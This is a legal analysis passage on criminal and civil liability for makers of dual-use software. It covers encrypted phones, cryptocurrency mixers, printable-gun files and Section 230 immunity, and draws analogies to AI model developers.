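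*Corley* suggests that a legislature could ban the distribution of a narrowly defined kind of harmful software without violating the First Amendment. A test of what a model is "primarily designed" to do would probably spare a general-purpose model, because its developer trains it for many ordinary tasks, but it might catch a version that someone has retrained for fraud. The test would usually miss the harder case, a general-purpose model with a dangerous capability that its developer neither wanted nor promoted.

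Courts are still deciding how much protection functional code deserves. In February 2026 a federal appeals court adopted a five-factor test for when code is protected speech in a case about printable guns, as von Sohsten explains in *Is Code Protected Speech?*

### Phantom Secure's phones

Prosecutors have convicted people who built or sold privacy tools, but mostly when they had evidence well beyond the tool's ability to keep secrets. Vincent Ramos ran Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold modified BlackBerry phones. The company removed the camera, microphone and GPS, and routed PGP-encrypted messages through servers in places like Panama and Hong Kong. A six-month subscription cost about $2,000 to $3,000. An existing customer generally had to vouch for a new one, and the company could remotely erase a phone after the police seized it.

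In 2018 federal prosecutors in San Diego charged Ramos with a racketeering conspiracy and with conspiring to aid drug trafficking. Ramos had told undercover officers posing as traffickers that the company made the phones for drug trafficking too. He pleaded guilty to the racketeering charge that October, so no jury tested the government's theory. In May 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit $80 million.

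Encryption was a small part of the case against Ramos. Zimmermann had published the underlying method for anyone to use and could not destroy a stranger's messages. Ramos chose his customers, kept them as subscribers and intervened when one was arrested. This conduct resembles the special treatment that the Supreme Court found missing in *Taamneh*.

### Samourai Wallet

Bitcoin records every payment on a public ledger, the blockchain, so investigators can often follow stolen money from one address to the next. A mixer makes this harder by combining many people's transactions. Some people use mixers to hide the proceeds of crime, and others use them to keep strangers from seeing how much they own or whom they pay.

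Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill created Samourai Wallet, a phone app with a mixer called Whirlpool. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Superseding Indictment* describes how it worked:

1. A user chose a pool, for example one for pieces of about 0.05 bitcoin. The app split the user's money into pieces of that size and sent Samourai its fee.
2. Samourai's server picked four other pieces already in the pool and told the users' phones about them.
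3. The phones carried out one joint transaction, in which five addresses paid five new addresses the same amounts. An observer could not easily tell which payment belonged to whom.
4. The server kept mixing the pieces with new ones, at no further charge, until the user withdrew them.

The private keys needed to spend the coins stayed on users' phones, so Samourai never held the coins as a bank holds deposits, but its server organised every mix.

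Prosecutors charged the founders with conspiring to launder money and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Much of their evidence came from the founders' own words. When someone on a criminal forum asked how to "clean dirty BTC", Hill recommended Whirlpool, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025). Rodriguez urged the hackers of a social media platform to send their proceeds to Samourai, and in a private message he described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". Material for investors listed "Dark/Grey Market participants" among the expected customers.

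The founders' supporters answered that software which never takes custody of money does not transmit it. This argument had support from staff at the Treasury's financial crime agency, who had told prosecutors in 2023 that, under the agency's guidance, Samourai's lack of custody strongly suggested it was not a money transmitter. The defence learned of this only in 2025. No jury heard it, because both men pleaded guilty that summer to the second conspiracy count, admitting that they had conspired to run a business that knowingly transmitted criminal proceeds. Money Laundering News (2025) reported Rodriguez's plea.

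In November 2025 Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000. The men also forfeited about $6.4 million in fees. The government said that more than $237 million of the more than $2 billion that passed through Samourai was criminal money. In December President Trump told reporters that he would look at a pardon for Rodriguez, according to The Block's *Trump to review pardon for Samourai Wallet co-founder Keonne Rodriguez*.

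Taken at face value, Hill's forum post would satisfy even the demanding *Cox* rule, because it encouraged a customer to misuse the service. The custody dispute is harder to decide. The AI equivalent of Samourai's server is a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers even if the user supplies the plan and keeps the result.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, raised the question of control more sharply. It relied on smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain. A user deposited a fixed amount and later withdrew the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that showed they had made one of the deposits but not which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the central contracts, which then kept running whatever the developers did.

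In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer lawfully use it, and six of them sued. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour. The sanctions statute let the government block foreigners' "property", and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from using them. The court acknowledged the danger of leaving such software beyond the statute's reach, but said that Congress would have to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

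The ruling interpreted the word "property" in one statute and did not establish that the people who wrote the contracts were innocent. Roman Storm, a co-founder, went on trial in New York in July 2025 on three conspiracy counts: laundering money, violating sanctions and operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors pointed to the parts of the service that Storm and his partners still ran, especially the website through which most people reached the contracts, and to the money they made from a related digital token. They showed the jury a picture of Storm in a T-shirt with a washing machine on it, and said the founders knew that hackers were using the service and kept it going.

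Storm's lawyers replied that he had written a privacy tool with lawful users, had no agreement with any hacker and could not have stopped the contracts. The founders had added a filter to the website to block sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors called the filter ineffective because users could bypass the website and use the contracts directly.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two counts. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the undecided counts.

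The split makes sense given what each count required. A person commits the money-transmitting offence by running a business that transmits funds he knows to be criminal proceeds, even if he would prefer that criminals not use it. Congress made knowledge enough for this type of service, whereas the Supreme Court required intent in *Cox*. Legislators could write a similar knowledge rule for companies that host AI models without changing the general law of aiding and abetting. They would have to define the required knowledge carefully, because every large AI developer knows that some of its users are criminals, just as Storm knew that some of the money was stolen.

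Open-weight models resemble Tornado Cash's central contracts in that their developers can't switch them off, but developers often keep legal rights in the weights and license them to users. Storm's conviction suggests that giving up control over one component offers limited protection to someone who keeps running a profitable service around it. An open-weight developer that also sells access to its model through its own website would be in a similar position with respect to that website.

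### A change of policy

The Justice Department became less willing to bring such cases while these two were under way. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing cryptocurrency exchanges, mixers and wallets for the acts of their users or for unwitting breaches of regulations. Prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register his business but kept the rest of the case, saying he knew he was moving criminal money. They also continued the case against the Samourai founders.

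Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, said that writing code "without ill intent" is not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds where the software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and gives no third party custody and control of their assets. Prosecutors can still charge someone who runs a mixer that takes custody. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, though the main issues in the appeal were forensic evidence and the choice of court.

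A later administration can reverse a charging policy, so developers have also sought protection from Congress. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed a cryptocurrency bill under which developers who never control customers' funds would not count as money transmitters merely for publishing or maintaining software. Such a law would protect the author of a mixer's code more securely than a charging policy does. It would not have protected Ramos, whose offence did not depend on holding anyone's money.

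## Printable firearms and the bans on sharing their files

Most encryption software left the State Department's weapons list in 1996, but technical data about guns stayed on it, so the department could still use the export rules against Defense Distributed's pistol files in 2013. The dispute later moved to state bans on sharing such files.

### From a design file to a gun

A printable gun usually starts as a computer-aided design (CAD) file, a digital model that a user can rotate, measure and alter. A printer cannot use this file directly, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in February 2026 against a group of file publishers, explains the remaining steps. The user opens the file in a free program called a slicer, which turns the model into instructions known as gcode. The printer follows them to lay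 down melted plastic in layers until the part is finished. A computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) file can go straight into the machine.

Many people print only the frame or receiver, which houses the working parts. American law generally treats that piece as the firearm, so it must carry a serial number, and a dealer who sells one must run a background check. Buyers can usually get the other parts without a check, so someone who prints the frame and buys the rest can make an untraceable "ghost gun". A suitable printer costs about $200 and a spool of plastic $20 to $30. California's investigators printed and assembled a handgun in about eight and a half hours.

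A design file looks like a blueprint that somebody might study, while a machine-ready file looks more like part of the machine. The difference matters in court but much less in practice, because anyone with slicing software can convert a design file into a machine-ready one.

### The federal dispute

Defense Distributed, a company founded by Cody Wilson, posted the files for a single-shot pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to remove the files until officials decided whether the export rules covered them. Lawfare reports that the company complied, and that the department eventually decided the rules covered six of the original files.

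In 2015 the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the department and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let them publish during the case. According to *The Right to Share Arms?*, they had to show that they would probably win, that they faced irreparable harm, that this harm outweighed any harm to the government, and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. The trial judge refused. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal, reasoning that the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest in its constitutional rights.

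The majority reasoned that the company's loss would be temporary, since it could publish later if it won, while the government's would be permanent. In a passage quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016), the majority said that files posted under an injunction "would remain online essentially forever", even if the company later lost. This reasoning let the court decide the appeal without saying whether the files were protected speech. When the full court declined to rehear the case in March 2017, the dissenters criticised the panel for avoiding that question.

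The government was still defending its position that November, when the Department of Justice filed its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) asking the Supreme Court not to take the case. About seven months later the government settled, and the State Department agreed to let the company publish and to pay almost $40,000 towards the company's legal costs. Von Sohsten points out that the settlement left the First Amendment question unresolved.

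A group of states led by Washington sued to stop the settlement. On 31 July 2018, the day before the company planned to reopen its library of files, a federal judge in Seattle temporarily blocked the rule change. He ruled against the department again in 2019. In 2020 the government moved control over most gun files to the Commerce Department, and the states sued again and won an injunction. An appeals court lifted it in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. Under the Commerce rules, a person needs a licence to post a machine-ready file for a gun, frame or receiver on the open internet. The rules are looser for files that are not machine-ready, so federal law does give some weight to the difference.

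### New Jersey's letter and statute

In July 2018, New Jersey also acted outside Washington's lawsuit when its attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. In a letter quoted by Reason, he wrote that posting them was "no different than driving to New Jersey and handing out hard-copy files". He argued that publication broke the state's public nuisance and negligence laws, because people could use the files to make untraceable guns and illegal assault weapons. He also urged the company's internet providers to drop it.

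No court has ruled on whether Grewal was right about negligence. The company took its files off the website and sued him in Texas. From August to November it mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead.

In November 2018 New Jersey passed a statute, so it no longer had to rely on the contestable theory. The statute makes it a second-degree crime, normally punishable by five to ten years in prison, to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The ban applies to design files and other code, stored as a digital model, that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or a component. "Distribute" includes giving a file away, displaying it or offering it online. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone printed the gun.

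Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020. It now sends them by encrypted transfer rather than open download, and refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The statute therefore changed the behaviour of a company that had a known address and wanted to stay in business. It led the company to build the kind of access controls that open-weight AI developers do not use.

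### What the Third Circuit decided

The company's challenge to the statute ended up in New Jersey after a long argument over which court should hear it. A trial judge dismissed the case, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause wrote for all three judges in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

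Krause's reasoning depends on a distinction between coverage and protection. A law regulating an activity has to pass a First Amendment test only if the Amendment covers that activity, and covered speech is protected if the law fails the test. Krause borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank can teach somebody how to rob one, but it isn't speech. Similarly, a ban on spreading ransomware wouldn't be unconstitutional merely because programmers express themselves in code.

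In *Junger*, the encryption case, the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score because both convey ideas to trained readers. Krause rejected the comparison, writing that playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without conveying any idea to anyone. She held that "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment, and that anyone who invokes the Amendment must show that the code is more than that.

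Defense Distributed also argued that its files were "information", which the Supreme Court has sometimes treated as speech. Krause thought they were more like the aeronautical charts discussed in the mushroom-guide case, which pilots rely on as tools rather than evaluate as arguments.

A court in the Third Circuit must now look at five things to decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code:

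- **Its technical nature.** It may be source code or object code, for example.
- **How people use it in context.** A court asks what the writer or user actually does with the code.
- **Who is communicating with whom.** One programmer may be explaining a method to another, or a person may simply be giving a machine a command.
- **Its purpose.** Code can perform a function, express an idea, or do both.
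- **What it communicates, if anything.**

The company's complaint failed because it did not identify which files the statute prohibited or explain how the files were expressive. The company had listed various formats and "files concerning" the Liberator, but some of its files were plain text about federal gun laws, and New Jersey had not banned those. As far as the judges could tell, a file "concerning" the Liberator might be a history of the pistol. On expression, the company had said only that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter". The trial judge had offered it a chance to add the missing details, and it declined.

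The court rejected the argument that "may be used" was too vague for a criminal law, because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. It dismissed a Second Amendment claim because nobody had alleged being prevented from printing a gun. But it did not decide whether the First Amendment covers CAD or CAM files for guns, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if it does. It also did not consider whether the law is a prior restraint or bans too much.

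Both sides of the gun debate have read more into the decision than that. Everytown, a gun-safety organisation that supported New Jersey in the case, published Everytown Law's commentary *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. On the other side, Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reports that the court found pure code unprotected because it is not expressive. But Krause said that some code is expressive, and a better-drafted complaint about the same files could still succeed.

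The test's results are hard to predict because Krause did not rank or weight the five factors. An AI developer fighting a ban on releasing model weights would find the test difficult, because the developer would have to plead specifically who studies the weights and what they learn. A chatbot's ordinary prose answers do not raise this difficulty, because they are already words for a human reader.

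New Jersey's statute might also apply to a chatbot that wrote a printable-gun file for a user in the state. The statute does not specify a state of mind, and New Jersey courts normally read a requirement of knowledge into such crimes. A developer that did not know its model had produced the file would therefore have a good defence, but a much weaker one if it had seen the model produce such files repeatedly and had not tried to stop it.

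### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when a code's function matters. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech from the start and considered its function only when deciding how much regulation the Constitution allows. The Third Circuit considers function first and may never examine the regulation. The company adds that the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley*, the DVD case, follows the *Junger* approach, and that in 2022 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., described the circuits as being in agreement. Two weeks after Krause's opinion, a federal judge in Florida adopted her test and denied temporary relief to another publisher of gun files.

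The disagreement is real, but it may matter less to the outcome than the company suggests. Corley's code counted as speech, and he still lost. If the justices adopted the *Junger* rule, New Jersey would have to justify its statute, and it has a strong reason in keeping untraceable guns from people who cannot pass a background check. The state would have more trouble defending the ban's breadth, since it also covers showing a file to someone who only wants to study it. The company has refused to describe its files in more detail, which is a reason for the Court to wait for a case with a fuller record.

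The petition also raises a dispute over which court should hear the case. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that a Texas judge should not have sent the case to New Jersey, but the New Jersey court declined three times to send it back. The Supreme Court could resolve the petition on that point alone, without ruling on code, and the case might then restart in Texas.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition, but on 24 September the Supreme Court asked it for a response. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it shows some interest but does not mean that the Court will take the case. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, showed no new date for the justices to consider the petition.

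### Suits over gun files

California's civil law goes further than New Jersey's. Since 2023 the state has prohibited people from distributing code for printing guns to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. Since January 2026 it has also prohibited "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly" aiding, promoting or facilitating the unlawful manufacture of guns. Recklessness is a much lower standard than the intent *Cox* requires in copyright cases or the knowing help the Supreme Court required in *Taamneh*.

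On 6 February 2026 the state's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney used both rules to sue the Gatalog Foundation, the related company CTRLPew and three individuals. They allege that the defendants offer files for more than 150 guns and banned accessories, with instructions for printing and assembly, and that an investigator in San Francisco downloaded a design with a few keystrokes. They want an injunction and civil penalties. According to the complaint, someone used a gun based on a design from Gatalog's predecessor to kill Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in 2024. The state cites the killing to show the danger and is not seeking compensation for Thompson's family.

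CTRLPew sued the California officials in federal court in Florida within days, calling its guides and design files "expressive works and technical instructions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). The judge in this case adopted Krause's test. CTRLPew and its principal, Alexander Holladay, have since amended the complaint to add claimants. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) emphasises that neither website is hosted in California. The two sides are therefore also fighting over whether one state can control what a publisher in another state puts on the open internet. Any state law on open-weight models would raise the same problem.

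In October, San Diego County's lawyers sued Polymaker, a large maker of 3D printer filament. They allege that the company marketed ordinary plastic to gun enthusiasts, according to Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker*. California regulates anything that a company markets as material for a gun's frame, so under the county's theory, advertising alone can make a spool of ordinary filament a regulated gun part. As in *Grokster*, the case against the supplier depends on how it promoted the product.

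There is no well-known case of a court ordering a publisher of gun files to compensate a shooting victim. A victim who sued would face several obstacles. It may be impossible to prove which publisher's file produced an unmarked gun, especially when the same design circulates in altered copies. The publisher may never have known of the shooter. A publisher could also argue that its files have a lawful use, unlike the murder manual in *Rice*, which had no believable one, because hobbyists in most states may legally make guns for themselves. The federal immunity for gun companies is probably a smaller obstacle, since it protects licensed makers and sellers of guns and gun parts, and a file is not a gun or a part.

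### Printers that refuse to print guns

Legislators have also begun to regulate the printers themselves. In May 2026 New York became the first state to require 3D printers to block the production of guns, according to Everytown for Gun Safety's *New York Shuts Down the ‘Plastic Pipeline’* (2026). Printers sold there will have to compare each design with a database of known gun parts and refuse to print anything too similar, according to *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 May, but sellers do not have to comply yet. A task force must first recommend technical standards, and the state can act against sellers only once the resulting regulations are in place. A similar California bill, AB 2047, was still before the legislature in June, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed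 Guns*.

Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* calls reliable blocking of gun parts essentially impossible. A user could attach a gun part to a model of an elephant, print it and cut the elephant off. Napster's sound-recognition filter only had to match copies of known recordings, whereas a printer's software has to detect whether an unfamiliar shape could be part of a gun. A determined user will probably get round the check or use an older printer. The check could still stop a teenager who downloads and prints a popular design, unless it also blocks so many brackets and pipe fittings that owners disable it.

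### What a ban can do once copies exist

Police are recovering far more ghost guns than they used to, but most of the available figures do not separate printed guns from those made with kits or unfinished metal and plastic parts. According to the California Attorney General, police in the state recovered 26 ghost guns in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025, although the totals for 2024 and 2025 include devices that convert guns to automatic fire. Nationally, recoveries of suspected ghost guns rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. Everytown has gathered figures for printed guns alone from about 20 police departments, which together recovered just over 30 in 2020 and more than 325 in 2024. This suggests rapid growth from a low base, though some of the increase may reflect officers getting better at recognising printed parts.

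These figures cannot show whether the bans work, because many other things have changed since New Jersey's took effect in 2018 and California's in 2023. In 2025, for example, the Supreme Court upheld federal rules on gun kits, which California says made printing more attractive to people who want to avoid a background check. In August 2026, however, a judge permanently barred the government from enforcing some of its rules on unfinished frames against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026).

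No ban can remove the Liberator from circulation. Defense Distributed says that people have downloaded its files millions of times, and someone in New Jersey can get a copy from a friend in Pennsylvania. A statute alone does not clear files from the internet either. California's investigator found the Gatalog files more than two years after the state's ban began. But a ban can make files harder to find and discourage companies from building a business around them. That has some value because printed guns are still improving. Newcomers benefit from tested designs, clear instructions and help with malfunctions, and the people who provide these are easier to sue than someone who anonymously posts a copy on a foreign server.

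The Fifth Circuit's point about permanence therefore supports acting before publication far more than acting afterwards. It applies equally to open model weights, although their release is a little less final for two reasons. First, a pistol design works as well in ten years as it does today, whereas newer models soon overtake an old one. An old model that can help someone make a weapon still keeps that ability, however. Second, the largest open-weight models need expensive computers that many users rent. A government that missed the chance to stop a release could regulate the companies that rent out those computers, much as New York is trying to regulate printers, but this would not control a model small enough to run on a laptop.

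## Section 230: immunity for users' content and its limits

Defense Distributed posted its own pistol files. If a customer had uploaded the same files to a general file-hosting site, Section 230 would probably have given the site a defence that Defense Distributed lacks in civil suits. Congress passed this immunity for other people's information in 1996, in response to a libel suit by a stockbroking firm.

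### The Prodigy problem

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, accused the Long Island brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel and asked for $200 million.

Libel law treats publishers more harshly than distributors. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter is responsible for it, much as if its own staff had written it. A bookshop is a distributor, and is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe, one of Prodigy's rivals, as a distributor because it did not review what appeared in its forums. CompuServe won because it had no reason to know about the statements it was sued over.

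Prodigy, which advertised itself as a family service, published rules for users, screened messages for offensive words and let its board leaders delete posts. In May 1995 a New York trial judge held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that this control made Prodigy a publisher. Trying to remove abuse therefore made a service responsible for whatever it missed, so ignoring users' messages was much safer. The ruling also gave services a reason to delete accusations that might be true. Stratton Oakmont had sued over posts accusing it of fraud, and its president later pleaded guilty to fraud.

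Representatives Ron Wyden and Chris Cox (no relation to Cox Communications) wrote Section 230 so that online services would not risk greater liability by moderating users' content. It became law in February 1996 as part of an act meant to keep indecent material away from children online. The Supreme Court struck down the act's main restrictions on indecency the following year, but Section 230 remained in force.

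### What the section protects

Section 230(c)(1) forbids courts to treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another source. A defendant has to establish three things:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a category that includes websites, apps and internet providers.
2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information. Courts usually ask what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability. If the answer is to review, remove or edit what users posted, the claim treats it as a publisher.
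3. The information came from another "information content provider". The statute defines this as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service that helps to create a post can therefore lose its protection for that post, even if a user wrote most of it.

Section 230(c)(2) separately protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects companies that supply filtering tools. Prodigy could have relied on this provision if a user had sued over a deleted message, and on section 230(c)(1) if someone had sued over a message it left up.

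The immunity has several exceptions. It does not affect federal criminal law, so it would not have helped the founders of Samourai Wallet. It also does not affect intellectual property law, which is why record labels could sue Napster and why Congress created a separate safe harbour for copyright in 1998. Congress also preserved communications privacy statutes, and in 2018 it ended immunity from some sex-trafficking claims. States can enforce their own laws, including criminal laws, only if those laws are consistent with Section 230.

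### A prank about the Oklahoma City bombing

The first major appeal showed how much Section 230 could protect. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with slogans mocking the victims. Whoever posted the message told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran ran his business from that number, so he could not easily change it. He complained to AOL, which removed the message, but similar ones appeared. By the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes.

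Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the messages, failing to block new ones and refusing to post a retraction. He argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher, so it could still be liable as a distributor once he had told it about the prank. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. It held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, and that Section 230 bars claims over a service's decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter someone else's material. AOL was therefore immune even after Zeran had notified it.

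The judges worried that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about, because investigating each complaint would cost more than removing the message. Congress accepted that risk for copyright a year later, when it adopted notice and takedown. As a result, a film studio that complains about a pirated clip has a much stronger legal position than a person who complains about a false accusation.

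Other federal appeals courts adopted the *Zeran* reading. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had read the immunity too broadly and that Congress may have meant to leave distributor liability in place, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

### Questionnaires, speed filters and recommended videos

Claimants have since tried to show that their complaint concerns something the company did itself. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered a website that matched people looking for housing. Before using it, people had to choose answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The site used the answers to decide which listings they could see. Two housing groups argued that this broke anti-discrimination laws.

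The court held that a service loses immunity if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers and using them to filter listings. But it kept its immunity for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked, even though some wrote discriminatory comments. Losing immunity did not make Roommates.com liable in the end, because the court decided in 2012 that housing discrimination laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

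Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the 2008 opinion, wanted courts to resolve close cases in favour of immunity. He warned that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites", because clever lawyers could nearly always argue that a site had encouraged its users' unlawful conduct. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Wyden and Chris Cox have both endorsed Kozinski's interpretation.

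In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a negligent-design claim against Snap, the company that makes Snapchat. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many young people believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. One of the passengers had opened the filter shortly before the crash, and the parents of the two passengers sued Snap. They were suing it as the maker of a product, because Snap could have removed the filter without reviewing any user's messages.

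Plaintiffs can't always avoid Section 230 by calling a feature defective. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend had impersonated him on a dating app and sent about 1,100 strangers to his home and workplace. The man argued that the app was defective because it could not detect or block the impersonator. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred his claims, because the harm came from the false profiles and the supposed defect was a failure to police them. Most victims of a tool's users are in Herrick's position rather than that of the parents in *Lemmon*, because something a user posted hurt them.

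A failure to warn is easier to separate from publishing. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a claim by a woman who said two men had found her through a modelling website and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner already knew about the men and could have warned users without removing anything. She still had to prove that the owner owed her a duty. By the same reasoning, Section 230 might not bar the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, even if the section covered the chatbot's replies.

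Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's own recommendations. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let her mother sue. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had earlier that year treated some platforms' selection and arrangement of posts as their own expression under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, they were not information from somebody else, which is all that Section 230 covers.

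This reasoning has two weaknesses. The Supreme Court expressly did not address algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, and TikTok's may work largely that way. Congress also wanted services to be able to choose what to publish without risking liability after *Stratton Oakmont*. The letters a newspaper prints still come from its readers, even though choosing them is the newspaper's own expression.

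The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a pastor murdered with eight other people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the gunman. The court held that ranking and arranging users' posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claim.

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court left open whether Section 230 immunity covers recommendations. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230 because the family's claims seemed bound to fail anyway under *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided the same day.

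### The social-media trials of 2026

The design theory reached a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., testified that she had started using social media as young as six. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube as defendants.

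On 25 March the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta must pay 70 per cent and YouTube 30 per cent, as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, split roughly the same way. The $6 million total is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar suits are pending.

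Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to set the verdict aside. Meta argued that the woman was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. YouTube argued that the First Amendment protected it because likes, notifications and curated feeds are forms of speech. It also argued that punitive damages required evidence that it actually believed it was harming young people, and that there was none.

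On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the social media addiction verdict against Meta and Google. She found substantial evidence that the companies' features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also held that Section 230 does not address design choices, and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content.

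Meta's argument has some force, because autoplay would not hold anyone's attention if the videos were dull. K.G.M. can answer that her claim did not require Meta to remove any particular post. That answer is more persuasive for autoplay and late-night notifications than for a curated feed, because choosing which posts to show is close to what publishers do. An appeals court might therefore treat the features differently, and would then have to decide whether some of them alone are enough to uphold the verdict. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their full arguments later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

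In the federal cases, trial judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied Section 230 to some of the claims against Meta and TikTok but not others, and the companies tried to appeal before any trial. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen. A defendant can normally appeal only after a final judgment, except over some immunities that are meant to spare a defendant the lawsuit itself. The court held that Section 230 does not qualify for this exception because it "merely provides a defense to liability" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw).

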